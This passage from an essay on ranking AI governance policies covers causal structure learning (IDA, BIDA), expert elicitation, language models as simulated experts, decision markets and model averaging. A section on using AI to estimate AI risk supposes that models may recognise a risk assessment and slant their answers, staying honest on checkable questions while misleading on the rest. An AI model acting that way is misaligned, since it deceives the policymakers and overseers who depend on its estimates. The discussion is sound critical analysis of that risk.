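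An ordinary regression can rank the same causes very differently. In another of their examples, a one-unit increase in one variable directly raises the outcome by 2, but it also raises two other variables by 0.8 each, and each of those lowers the outcome by 1 per unit. The regression coefficients are 2, −1 and −1, so the first variable seems the most important. But its total effect, which is what a government would get by acting on it, is 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4, the smallest of the three in magnitude.

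IDA has passed one demanding test against real interventions. *Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data* (Maathuis, Colombo and colleagues, 2010) applied it to measurements of 5,361 genes in 63 ordinary yeast cultures, then checked its predictions against experiments that had deleted 234 of the genes one at a time. Of IDA's 50 strongest predicted effects, 33 were among the largest tenth of the effects measured in those experiments. Random guessing would find about five, and two standard regression methods found ten and eight. On simulated networks of ten genes, the number of correct predictions among IDA's top ten varied from one to five.

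The yeast result is encouraging for finding a few strong effects among more than a million candidates. But the laboratory grew all the cultures under the same conditions, and deleting a gene is close to a perfect intervention. Policies rarely have either advantage. Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues warn in *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation* (2016) that many such methods are unstable and unreliable, especially in systems with many variables.

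### BIDA: averaging the effects

IDA relies on a single equivalence class, which may well be wrong when there is little data. Pensar and colleagues' Bayesian version, BIDA, takes all graphs into account. The backdoor adjustment needs only the parents of the policy variable, so graphs in which that variable has the same parents give the same estimate. BIDA therefore computes the posterior probability of each parent set, estimates the effect with each set, and combines the estimates, weighting each by the probability of its parent set.

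The result is a distribution for the effect, often with a spike at zero for the graphs in which the outcome causes the policy variable. With unlimited data, the distribution shrinks to the effects that the equivalent graphs allow, which may still include several very different values. In the example with 60 developers, the effect of audits is a drop of about 40 percentage points with probability 0.49 and zero otherwise. The average is a drop of about 20 points, which shouldn't be read as a forecast because none of the three graphs gives that effect. It can still be a sensible basis for a decision, a question that Kaptein has studied in simulations.

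### Categorical data and nine test networks

The original BIDA assumes that variables are continuous and their effects linear. Kvisgaard and Pensar extend it to categorical variables, which suit policy questions better because a country either has an audit rule or doesn't. Their version estimates each probability from counts and starts every count slightly above zero, so that a combination missing from the data doesn't get a probability of zero. It samples 1,000 graphs by partition MCMC instead of calculating the posterior exactly.

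They also found that their preferred method of adjustment gave considerably more accurate estimates than adjusting for all parents. If a sampled graph has no path of arrows from the policy variable to the outcome, this method sets the effect to exactly zero. Otherwise it adjusts only for the parents needed to remove confounding.

Kvisgaard and Pensar first compared BIDA with two other Bayesian methods, Bestie and CCDV, on random networks of 10 and 20 yes-or-no variables. BIDA was about as accurate as Bestie, the better of the two, and took seconds, while Bestie took up to a couple of minutes. CCDV took several hours even for 10 variables.

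They then used nine standard networks with 8 to 76 variables, on subjects from lung disease to printer faults. From each network they drew 30 datasets at each of three sizes (300, 1,000 and 3,000 observations) and compared BIDA with the original IDA and a later variant, optimal IDA. BIDA's estimates were more accurate overall, and it was usually better at ranking real effects above absent ones and strong effects above weak ones. But it did rather poorly on two networks, Sachs and Water2, because the sampler visited very few graphs. Sachs has only 11 variables, so sampling can fail even on a small network.

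Ranking the effects within each sample and averaging the ranks worked better for finding which effects exist at all, but averaging their sizes worked better for finding the strongest fifth. An effect that is large in a few improbable graphs can have a high average size but a low average rank. Optimal IDA had smaller errors than the original IDA but ranked effects less well, because it estimated many effects as zero. Most effects really were zero, so these estimates kept its average error low.

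Kvisgaard and Pensar measure an effect by how much the probabilities of the outcome differ between settings of the policy variable. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. In the displacement graph, licensing raises the chance of harm from 10% to 14%, a divergence of about 0.0019. Security standards (option C) lower it to 7%, a divergence of about 0.0015. Licensing would therefore rank first. An analyst can easily fix this by calculating expected loss from the outcome probabilities, which the method also estimates.

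A harder problem is the assumption that the data include every common cause. Kvisgaard and Pensar generated their data from networks and recorded every variable, so the assumption was true in all their tests. Suppose nobody records carelessness in the earlier audit example, where 65% of unaudited and 12% of audited developers have an incident. With enough data, BIDA would split the probability equally between the two directions of the arrow between audits and incidents, and report that audits cut the incident rate by about 27 percentage points on average, even though audits have no effect in that example. Kvisgaard and Pensar call the assumptions behind the causal reading strong and untestable, and recommend the method for choosing which effects to test by experiment.

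### School absence in Australia

Moreira and colleagues applied Bayesian structure learning to a real policy problem, frequent absence from school. They used a long-running survey of Australian children and reduced its answers to 12 yes-or-no variables, including parents' employment, the family's finances, sleep problems, health and enjoyment of school. After dropping incomplete records, they had 20,890 observations of 10,090 children.

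Partition MCMC visited 276 different graphs, and the five most probable accounted for 80% of the probability. In all five, the family's finances, parents' employment and the child's sleep affected absence through health and enjoyment of school. An ordinary regression, by contrast, linked absence to a parent's heavy drinking and to watching television, neither of which was on a causal path in the most probable graph. It also missed learning disabilities, which in that graph reduced enjoyment of school and so increased absence.

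Moreira and colleagues are probably too confident when they conclude from the similarity of the top five graphs that there is little uncertainty about the causes of absence in this dataset. The sample contains about two observations per child, and treating them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All 276 graphs also use the same 12 variables, so their agreement can't rule out a common cause outside the list, such as the neighbourhood.

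Moreira and colleagues also argue that programmes to make school more enjoyable are unlikely to have a lasting effect unless governments also address money, sleep and health. This doesn't follow from the graph. An intervention that sets enjoyment from outside removes the arrows into it, so absence would fall even if families stayed poor. The argument needs a further assumption, for example that the programme's effect wears off when children sleep badly. Moreira and colleagues don't estimate how much any intervention would reduce absence, so a minister couldn't use the study to rank programmes.

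### The limits of AI governance data

The school study compared thousands of children, but there are very few leading AI developers. The smallest datasets in Kvisgaard and Pensar's tests had 300 observations, while the study of White House commitments covered only 16 companies. Few jurisdictions have rules written for the most advanced models, and those rules are recent. Recording each company every month would add rows but little information, because a company's practices usually change little from one month to the next. Using older data would mix in years when models were much weaker, so the probability tables may have changed since then.

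Some policies have no data. If no government in a dataset has licensed training runs, the licensing column contains only zeros. The data then provide no evidence on whether an arrow leads from licensing to unregulated developers, regardless of the number of rows.

Governments also tend to adopt policies in packages. Suppose every jurisdiction requires either both audits and incident reporting or neither. Their columns in the data are then identical, so an arrow from audits to harm fits exactly as well as an arrow from reporting to harm. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson, 2014) extends IDA to several interventions at once. The method still assumes no hidden variables, and with identical columns it could at best estimate the effect of the package.

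Hidden common causes are likely too. Public alarm about AI may lead both to new laws and to more caution at companies, so the laws would appear to cause caution that would have come anyway. A regulator that responds well can create the opposite error. If it tightens the rules just enough to offset each rise in danger, the rate of incidents stays flat and strictness seems unrelated to harm. Both IDA and BIDA assume that effects never cancel out like this, so they would leave out the real arrow from strictness to harm.

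Measuring an intervention's effect on a rare harm requires a very large sample. Under the practice graph, audits (option B) halve the chance of harm from 10% to 5% per period. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 430 periods with audits and 430 without. For a global catastrophe, researchers have only one world to observe, and we hope the catastrophe never happens.

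### Questions with usable data

Data on the steps before harm are more informative than data on harm itself. Under the displacement graph, licensing leads to a run by an unregulated developer with probability 0.5 per period, whereas the compute graph has no such runs. One period under licensing without such a run would double the weight of the compute graph relative to the displacement graph. One period without harm would multiply it by only 0.96/0.86, or about 1.1. Foreign developers make some large runs even without licensing, so a real observation would be less decisive, but still more informative than waiting for harm.

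The link from compute to capability has the best data. The two analyses described earlier used 809 and 179 models, which varied widely in compute. Well-funded developers may also have better data and staff, but researchers can partly allow for this by comparing models from the same developer. Researchers can also measure how quickly open-weight models catch up.

Unlike catastrophes, cyberattacks happen often enough for researchers to count them. The incidents that Rodriguez and others collected can show which steps of an attack involve AI, but without comparable attacks that didn't use AI, they can't show how much harm it added. Security flaws are also numerous enough to count, as in the study of firms with early access to Anthropic's model.

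### Quasi-experiments and hidden causes

A quasi-experiment uses a rule that treats similar developers differently for reasons unrelated to how careful they are, such as a size threshold or a start date that differs between countries. A common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the changes in the two groups. If incidents per developer fall from 5 to 3 where a new audit rule applies and from 5 to 4 where it doesn't, the estimated effect is the difference between the two drops, a reduction of 1. This removes the influence of hidden causes that stay constant over time, but it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

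Difference-in-differences could overstate the effect of a licensing law if developers move their training runs to countries the law doesn't cover. Suppose the covered countries have 50 large runs a year in total, the uncovered countries have another 50, and the law moves 10 runs from the first group to the second. The counts become 40 and 60, so the method would give an estimate of 20 runs removed, even though the world total is still 100. The more runs move, the more effective licensing would look. A study of licensing therefore has to count runs everywhere, or compare the covered countries with places where developers couldn't have moved.

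Even a sound quasi-experiment measures only one link in the graph. An estimate of how far audits improve practice could replace a guess in the practice graph, but it wouldn't establish how much harm weak practice causes. The estimate also applies best to developers like those in the comparison. A study that uses a size threshold estimates the effect for developers just above and below it, but the largest companies are well above it and may respond differently.

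Other methods allow for hidden causes but give less definite answers. Fast causal inference (FCI) uses the same kind of tests as IDA, but marks each link to show whether the data determine its direction or imply a hidden common cause. It can sometimes rule out a hidden cause if there are enough variables, but data on audits and incidents alone would leave both the direction of the link and the role of a hidden cause undecided.

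We can also calculate the range of effects consistent with the data, whatever the hidden causes. In the earlier example of 60 developers, half were audited, with 6 incidents among the audited and 18 among the rest. If everyone had an audit, the 6 incidents would remain, and anywhere from none to all of the 30 newly audited developers might have one, so the incident rate would be between 10% and 60%. If nobody had an audit, the same reasoning gives 30% to 80%. Compared with a ban on audits, compulsory audits could therefore lower the rate by as much as 70 percentage points or raise it by as much as 30. Adding more developers with the same rates would not narrow this range, but assigning audits by lottery, with full compliance, would reduce it to a single estimate with an ordinary margin of error.

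## Obtaining structures and weights from experts

Nobody has enough data to tell which of the compute, practice and displacement graphs is right, so an analyst who wants structure weights has to get most of them from experts. Experts can also supply the graphs themselves and the probabilities inside them. Researchers have the most experience eliciting the probabilities, which are also the easiest to check.

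### Drawing the graphs

Experts usually settle the arrows before they give any probabilities, because a variable's table depends on which arrows point to it. An analyst can proceed in six steps:

1. Agree on the options, the harm and the period.
2. List the variables, and define each so precisely that two people who knew all the facts would give it the same value. "Weak practice" fails this test until someone says which precautions count.
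3. For each pair of variables, ask whether changing one would change the other if everything else on the list stayed fixed. If so, draw an arrow.
4. Go back over the pairs with no arrow, ask about common causes missing from the list, and remove any loops.
5. Ask for the probabilities in each table.
6. Show the experts what the finished network implies, and let them revise it.

The last step can reveal that the graph is missing an arrow. Suppose an expert's tables imply a 5% chance of harm under audits, but the expert says 8% when asked directly. The expert may have in mind a route to harm that the graph lacks. Narrow questions make it easier to be sure that everyone is answering the same question, but experts who agree on every table entry can still disagree with the overall probability those entries imply. It is therefore worth asking for both the table entries and a direct estimate of the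 overall probability.

A medical example, *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020), follows much the same order. The researchers gave two experts training in probability and had them check an influence diagram before asking for numbers. They also ordered the questions to stop the experts from anchoring on the median (staying too close to a number they had already given). Both experts had helped build the diagram, so their approval was a weak test of it.

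The training matters because, according to the review *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), most people can't express what they know as probabilities. They will give numbers if asked, but perhaps after very superficial thought.

Merging the experts' graphs by majority vote on each arrow may produce a graph that none of them drew. Suppose one expert thinks that incidents lead to rules and rules improve practice. Another thinks that rules improve practice and practice affects incidents, and a third that practice affects incidents and incidents lead to rules. Each arrow gets two of the three votes, so the merged graph keeps all three arrows, which form a loop that a Bayesian network can't contain. Keeping the graphs separate and weighting them avoids this.

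### Asking for weights

To elicit weights, an analyst can ask each expert to divide 100 points among the rival graphs and "none of these". No simple graph is literally true, so it makes sense to ask which graph would come closest to predicting the effects of the options.

An analyst can check an expert's weights against the expert's predictions. In the invented example, licensing can push a large run to an unregulated developer only under the displacement graph, where the probability of that event is 0.5. An expert who puts the overall chance of such a run at 0.2 should therefore give the displacement graph a weight of 0.4. If the expert has already given it a weight of 0.1, the analyst can ask which answer to change.

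If an analyst plans to update the weights by Bayes' rule, the experts also have to give the weights they would have assigned before seeing the data. Otherwise the analyst counts the same evidence twice. This is hard when the data are events the experts have already read about.

Averaging the experts' weights can lose information. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) gives an example with three hypotheses that applies directly to the three graphs. Each graph starts with a weight of one third. One expert then learns that the practice graph is wrong, and another learns that the displacement graph is wrong. Both now give the compute graph a weight of one half, so the average is also one half. An analyst who sees only their weights can't tell whether the experts know the same thing or different things. If the experts talked, they would realise that only the compute graph is left.

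### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Experts study the question and answer it privately, then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. Afterwards they answer privately again, and the analyst combines these final answers. The discussion lets experts share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, but they don't have to reach a consensus.

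Murray and colleagues chose IDEA for SaferAI's cyber models. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Letting experts choose the confidence level is supposed to reduce the errors people make when asked for an interval at a fixed level, such as 90%.

The protocol didn't prevent all mistakes by SaferAI's nine experts. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same number for every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average, as one might expect if they knew that well-informed colleagues disagreed. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean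 of 0.38. A low correlation doesn't prove overconfidence, since the outlier may be right.

SaferAI's simulation gives all nine experts equal weight. The main alternative is to test the experts and give more weight to those who do well.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the best-known method for doing this. Experts answer the questions of interest and a set of seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

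The calibration score measures how well the expert's record fits those percentages. If *s*ᵢ is the share of *n* true answers that fell in interval *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the share that should have, then

$$I(s,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}, \qquad C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2n\,I(s,p)\right)$$

The calibration score *C* is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as this expert did. The information score measures how concentrated the expert's answers are compared with an even spread over the whole range the panel considered. An expert's weight is proportional to *C* times the information score, and is zero if *C* is below a cutoff.

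Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. The first expert's intervals contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true answers, which gives a calibration score of 0.68. The second expert gives much narrower ranges, and the true answers often fall outside them. The counts are 2, 3, 3 and 2, which gives a score of 0.10. Even if the second expert's information score is twice as high, the first expert gets 77% of the weight and the second gets 23%. Calibration affects the weights more because calibration scores can vary by factors of a thousand, while information scores usually vary much less.

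An expert who knows the answers too well can get a very low calibration score. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) gives the example of a seed question about the digits of pi. An expert who knows them will give a very narrow range centred on the truth. If this happens on all ten questions, and the analyst counts a true answer equal to the median as below it, all ten answers fall in the same interval. The calibration score is then about 0.001, and the cutoff would probably exclude the best expert on the panel. Good seed questions therefore have answers that experts can estimate but don't already know.

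Seed questions also add work. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten of them to estimate five quantities for a clinical trial. SHELF, the other method compared, uses a facilitated group discussion instead.

Researchers dispute whether performance weights are worth this trouble. The weights are almost certain to do well on the seed questions used to set them, so a fair test has to hold some questions back. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen held back one question at a time in 14 past studies and found no reliable advantage over equal weights. Cooke objected that this test is biased, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in predicting that same question. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke held back larger groups of questions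 in 33 later studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights in most of them.

The later evidence is stronger, and I expect performance weights to help when the seed questions closely resemble the questions of interest. But these tests show only that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others, not that the same experts are best at the questions whose answers nobody can check.

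This limits the method severely for AI policy. Analysts can easily write seed questions about near-term facts, such as how a new model will score on a benchmark or how many software flaws companies will disclose next quarter. Such questions are a reasonable test for someone who will estimate how quickly capabilities spread, but a poor test of whether someone understands how companies respond to licensing. No seed question can directly test whether the displacement graph is correct. Questions about the measured effects of inspections or licenses in other industries would at least test causal judgement, but they would not settle whether AI developers behave like, say, chemical companies.

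### Language models as estimators

For most of its scenarios, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts. Murray and colleagues checked the model's answers against those of human experts on the ransomware scenario.

For probabilities, the model's estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, they were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because the network multiplies the factors, these gaps compounded, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes ten or more times the model's. The model also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI system than from a less capable one, although it had been told that the stronger system could do everything the weaker one could.

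*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's report, so this isn't a fully independent check. The simulated panels came close to the human medians for probabilities and again differed on counts, but this time Opus 4.1's estimates of the increases were higher than the human experts' at high levels of AI capability. Whether language models underestimate quantities therefore seems to depend on the particular model or prompt.

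Some of the disagreement came from the wording. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay lose $550,000. When asked for the amount, four of the five simulated experts on each panel started by multiplying the two numbers. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified that they wanted the amount for victims who pay, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every capability level. Simulated experts can answer a corrected question without the second meeting that a human panel might have needed.

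In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels estimated the chance that someone with AI help would succeed in developing malware, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by only 5 points, which Lorenz and Fritz point out is less than the panels differed from each other. But GPT-5.1 must then have differed from the second panel by at least 11.6 points, and nobody knows which panel was right.

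Lorenz and Fritz also tested the models on questions with known answers, by hiding one AI agent's success rate on hacking tasks and showing the rates of the others. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents. The models' stated ranges were less reliable, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

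Five personas are not equivalent to five experts. In the repeat of SaferAI's study, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by only 0.5 after reading a summary of one another's answers. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and by 4.4 after the summary. Using models from several developers would therefore add more diversity than creating more personas.

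Two studies of older language models looked at priors for statistical models. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, asked language models for the likely size of each effect in a linear model, using 100 rewordings of the request, and combined the answers into a prior distribution. They tested the method on one artificial and five medical datasets, and at least one language model's prior beat an uninformative one on all six. In a study of 78 people with dementia, the method's predictions of urinary infections became accurate about 220 days sooner, because it needed fewer labelled examples.

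Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, had more mixed results. They compared language models' priors with those of six psychologists and found that the priors for correlations had little in common. They also asked the language models for typical December weather in 25 cities. In many cases, a simple model fitted to two observations did better than the language model's prior. The answers depended more on which language model they asked than on the task.

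Today's models are much more capable, so I wouldn't rely much on those error rates. The more lasting difference is that Capstick and colleagues had data to correct a bad prior, whereas a government asking for weights on rival causal graphs usually doesn't. Neither study tested that use.

Quarks and others (2025), at SaferAI, worked on cyber risk. Jackson and colleagues describe the resulting estimates as coherent and pointing in a plausible direction, but not yet proven accurate. Murray and colleagues say the simulated experts in those experiments resembled the more conservative human experts.

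### Using AI to estimate the risk from AI

Jackson and colleagues object that using language models as estimators is circular, because the models belong to the same family of systems whose risk is in question. If language models share a blind spot about what language models can do, asking more of them won't reveal it. As they become more capable, they may also recognise when they are taking part in a risk assessment and slant their answers.

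Jackson and colleagues reply that this isn't a reason to exclude language models altogether, given how few people know both AI and the relevant field. They call for validation, a mix of methods and human oversight. I find this convincing for estimates like the success rate of an attack step, because people can check a sample of the answers. I find it less convincing for structure weights, because a model could answer every checkable question honestly and still mislead on the ones nobody can check.

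A company that trains a language model has a stake in whether governments adopt licensing, and its training choices could affect the model's answers about licensing without anyone intending it. Human experts have conflicts of interest too, but they can declare them, and a panel can include people with opposing interests. Jackson and colleagues add that policymakers may distrust a simulated panel even if it is accurate.

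### Surveys about governance measures

Some researchers skip the causal model and ask experts which measures they favour. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices that leading developers might adopt. About 98% agreed that developers should carry out risk assessments before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict how people use their models, and hire people to attack those models. These answers show wide support but can't be used to rank the five practices, because nearly everyone endorsed them all.

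Risto Uuk and colleagues came closer to a ranking in a survey published in late 2024. They asked 76 experts how effective 27 measures would be against several kinds of large-scale risk. The experts gave the highest ratings to incident reporting, pre-deployment audits by outsiders and pre-deployment risk assessments. These are close to options B and C in the invented example. But we can't tell from a rating of "effective" how much harm a measure would prevent, or which causal graph the expert had in mind.

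The larger elicitations since then, including the one by Saeri and colleagues, have mostly covered risks rather than individual measures. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters of the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The study also examined safeguards, which makes it a better template for ranking policies. Its answers are probabilities of a defined harm, so an analyst could put them in a loss table.

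### Conditional forecasts

The 1.5% figure is a conditional forecast, a probability of harm if something else happens. The difference between 1.5% and 0.3% may not be due to the new abilities alone, because a world in which language models match top virologists probably also has better laboratory automation, and perhaps better defences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026, acknowledges that its forecasts under different scenarios of AI progress only "partially identify" the risk that rapid progress adds.

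For policies, the problem is the same as with voluntary audits, because governments adopt policies for reasons. Suppose the compute graph is right and that some periods are more dangerous than others. Alarmed governments are more likely to require licenses:

| | Dangerous period | Calm period |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of such a period | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Probability that the government adopts licensing | 0.8 | 0.1 |
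| Chance of harm without licensing | 28% | 4% |
| Chance of harm with licensing | 11.2% | 1.6% |

Licensing cuts harm by 60% in both kinds of period. If everyone had it, the chance of harm would be 4%, and if nobody did, it would be 10%, as in the loss table. But forecasters who don't know which kind of period is coming will correctly forecast

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{licensing}) = \frac{0.25 \times 0.8 \times 0.112 + 0.75 \times 0.1 \times 0.016}{0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.1} \approx 8.6\%$$

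and, by the same method, 5.7% without licensing. A minister who compared those two numbers would conclude that licensing increases harm, although every forecaster had done the job perfectly.

One remedy is to ask for separate forecasts for dangerous and calm periods, but this works only if the questioner knows which circumstances matter. Another is to ask what would happen if the government adopted licensing for a reason unrelated to the danger. That is the right question, but the answer is hard to score because governments rarely act for such reasons.

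### Decision markets

A decision market is designed to get conditional forecasts from traders with money at stake. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if harm occurs, with a separate market for each policy. The government adopts the policy whose market shows the lowest chance of harm and cancels all trades in the other markets. The economist Robin Hanson has promoted this idea for many years.

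Critics point out that the prices are conditional forecasts, so they can have the same bias. In the example above, the licensing contract would trade at 8.6% and the contract for no licensing at 5.7%. Hanson replies that this happens only if the decision depends on something the traders don't know. If they knew that the period was dangerous, the prices would be 11.2% and 28%, and licensing would correctly look better. He therefore wants insiders to be able to trade until just before the decision. The dispute is then about how much a government knows that traders don't. For AI policy, I think this would often be a lot, because officials may have confidential incident reports or intelligence about foreign developers.

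Cancelling trades on interventions that aren't adopted also gives traders a reason to manipulate prices. Suppose a trader knows that licensing is much safer than its price suggests, but audits look even safer and are about to be chosen. The trader profits from the licensing contract only if the government adopts licensing, and so has a reason to make audits look riskier by trading on them. If this works, it costs the trader nothing, because the government then cancels the trades on audits.

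Randomising some decisions addresses both problems. The government could announce that it will choose by lottery 5% of the time, and that trades will stand only when it does. A lottery doesn't depend on how dangerous the period is, so the contracts should trade at 4% and 10%, the effects the minister wanted to know. In 2011 Yiling Chen and colleagues showed that traders have a proper incentive to be honest if every option has some chance of adoption and payouts rise as that chance falls.

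The lottery can add little expected loss. Under the practice graph, the four options in the loss table have an average expected loss of 7.75, and the best has 5, so choosing at random 5% of the time adds about 0.14. The practical difficulties are greater. With four options, the lottery has a 1.25% chance of selecting each one, so payouts have to be 80 times as large to keep the same expected profit. A government would also have to keep its promise if the lottery selected doing nothing during an emergency. Finally, traders can't collect on bets about a catastrophe if it destroys the market.

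Randomising works better for small, repeated decisions, such as which developers must undergo an audit this year. Contracts could pay out on the number of security failures that inspectors later find, so within a year or two forecasters would have a track record on the effects of audits. A national licensing law can't be repeated in this way, so the weights on graphs that imply different effects for it would still depend largely on judgement.

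## Averaging over rival structures

Whether structure weights come from experts or from data, an analyst still has to combine them with the loss table. Model averaging does this in three steps. The analyst computes each option's expected loss under each structure, multiplies each result by that structure's weight, and adds up the products. The option with the lowest total ranks first. If *w*ₖ is the weight of structure *k*, and ELₖ(*a*) is the expected loss of option *a* under it, then

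$$EL(a) = \sum_k w_k \, EL_k(a), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

Suppose the government's advisers settle on weights of 0.5 for the compute graph, 0.3 for the practice graph and 0.2 for the displacement graph. The expected losses are

$$\text{A: } 0.5 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 14 = 7.5$$

$$\text{B: } 0.5 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 8 = 7.1$$

$$\text{C: } 0.5 \times 7 + 0.3 \times 7 + 0.2 \times 7 = 7.0$$

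and 10 for no action. Security standards (C) come first, although they are the best option only under the displacement graph, which the advisers consider the least likely of the three.

### Three summaries of one table

An adviser could also rank the options by their probability of being best, or trust the likeliest structure and ignore the others. The three methods disagree:

| Option | Expected loss | Probability of being best | Loss if the likeliest graph is right |
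|---|---|---|---|
| A: licensing | 7.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| B: audits | 7.1 | 0.3 | 8 |
| C: security standards | 7.0 | 0.2 | 7 |

Ranking the options by probability of being best exactly reverses their ranking by expected loss. The probability of being best depends on how often an option has the lowest loss, not on the size of the margin. Licensing's loss is 3 units lower than C's with probability 0.5, but 2 units higher with probability 0.3 and 7 units higher with probability 0.2, so its expected loss is 0.5 units higher. If licensing caused a loss of 50 under the displacement graph instead of 14, its probability of being best would still be 0.5.

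The probability of being best also depends on which other options are on the list. Adding a version of licensing with a loss of 3.9 under the compute graph would cut the original version's probability of being best from 0.5 to zero but leave its expected loss at 7.5. The probability of being best is useful for betting on which policy will turn out to have been right, but a government that wants to reduce harm needs the expected loss.

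The government would also choose A if it relied only on the most likely graph, the compute graph. A is the best choice if that graph is correct, but the advisers think there is an even chance that it isn't.

### How much the ranking depends on the weights

Let *p* be the weight of the compute graph, and split the remaining weight between the practice and displacement graphs in the same 3 to 2 ratio. The expected losses become

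$$\text{A: } 11 - 7p \qquad \text{B: } 6.2 + 1.8p \qquad \text{C: } 7$$

B ranks first if *p* is below about 0.44, C if it is between 0.44 and about 0.57, and A if it is higher. So moving *p* six or seven percentage points from 0.5 can change which one ranks first. Few experts could defend a weight that precisely. In Meyer's test, two people extracted probabilities by hand from the same paper, and their figures differed by as much as 30 points.

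Varying only *p* makes the ranking look more stable than it is, because the 3 to 2 ratio is also a guess. If the compute graph keeps its weight of 0.5 but the practice graph gets 0.35 and the displacement graph 0.15, A scores 7.25, B 6.95 and C 7, so B ranks first.

A small error in the weights can change which option ranks first, but it adds little expected loss, because the two leading options are almost equal near a threshold. If a government chose C because it believed *p* was 0.5, its expected loss would be only 0.08 higher than with B if the right weight was 0.4, and only 0.2 higher than with A if it was 0.6. A large error can add much more. A government that chose A when *p* should have been 0.2 would face an expected loss of 9.6, compared with 6.6 for B. If *p* is below one in seven, A is worse than doing nothing.

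Weights calculated from data can also depend on a technical choice that seems harmless. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model with a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1. Before seeing the data, the analyst describes the parameter with a bell curve centred on zero and 10 units wide. Making the curve 100 units wide would hardly affect the estimate, since both curves are almost flat between −1 and 1. But it would divide the model's posterior probability by about 10, for the same reason that the marginal likelihood penalises needless arrows.

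If the compute graph contained such a parameter, this change would reduce the graph's weight from 0.5 to 0.09. A's expected loss would rise to 10.4, and B would rank first with 6.4. Analysts who calculate weights from data should therefore report how the weights change when the priors inside each structure change.

### Counting one structure several times

Averaging assumes that the listed structures are real alternatives. If the three graphs have equal weights, A scores 9.0, while B and C tie at 7.0. Now suppose the analyst enters the compute graph four times, in versions that differ only in details such as how they measure compute, and weights all six graphs equally. The compute graph now has two-thirds of the total weight. A falls to 6.5 and ranks first, ahead of C at 7.0 and B at 7.5, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

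Yao and colleagues tested what this does to predictions. They gave an averaging program eight candidate models, then kept adding copies of one that was close to the truth but not the closest. Together, the copies received more and more of the weight, and the predictions got worse.

One remedy is to assign weights to families of structures first, then divide each family's weight among its members. If the compute family received one-third of the weight, A would score 9.0 again however many versions the analyst entered. Someone still has to decide which structures belong together, and counting shared arrows is a poor guide. The compute and displacement graphs differ by one arrow, but their results for licensing differ by 10 units. Two graphs with very different arrows are duplicates for this decision if they imply the same losses for every option.

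The problem is likely to arise with AI risk models because researchers borrow from one another. Experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe largely agreed that the field will need several models, and the paper suggests averaging them. It argues that confidence in a result should increase when models with different assumptions agree, and that agreement about the order of interventions may matter more than accurate estimates of damage. This reasoning holds if the models could have produced different results. But Jackson and colleagues also discuss building models from shared components, which would make them easier to compare but would also give them the same mistakes. SaferAI's nine cyber models all multiply the same four factors, so their agreement that a policy works would be little evidence that those are the right factors.

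### Kaptein's comparison of averaging and selection

Kaptein studied when averaging over causal structures leads to better decisions than choosing the most likely one. The analysis covers two variables, X and Y, and two structures. Either X causes Y, so changing X changes Y, or Y causes X, so changing X has no effect on Y.

Kaptein identifies three conditions under which averaging should matter:

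1. There is real uncertainty about the structure. If one structure is almost certain, both methods lead to the same action.
2. The best action differs substantially between the structures.
3. The loss is sensitive to the action, so that choosing the wrong one is costly.

Kaptein's formula for the minimum gain from averaging multiplies the sensitivity of the loss, the distance between the two best actions, the probability of the less likely structure, and the probability that selection picks the wrong structure.

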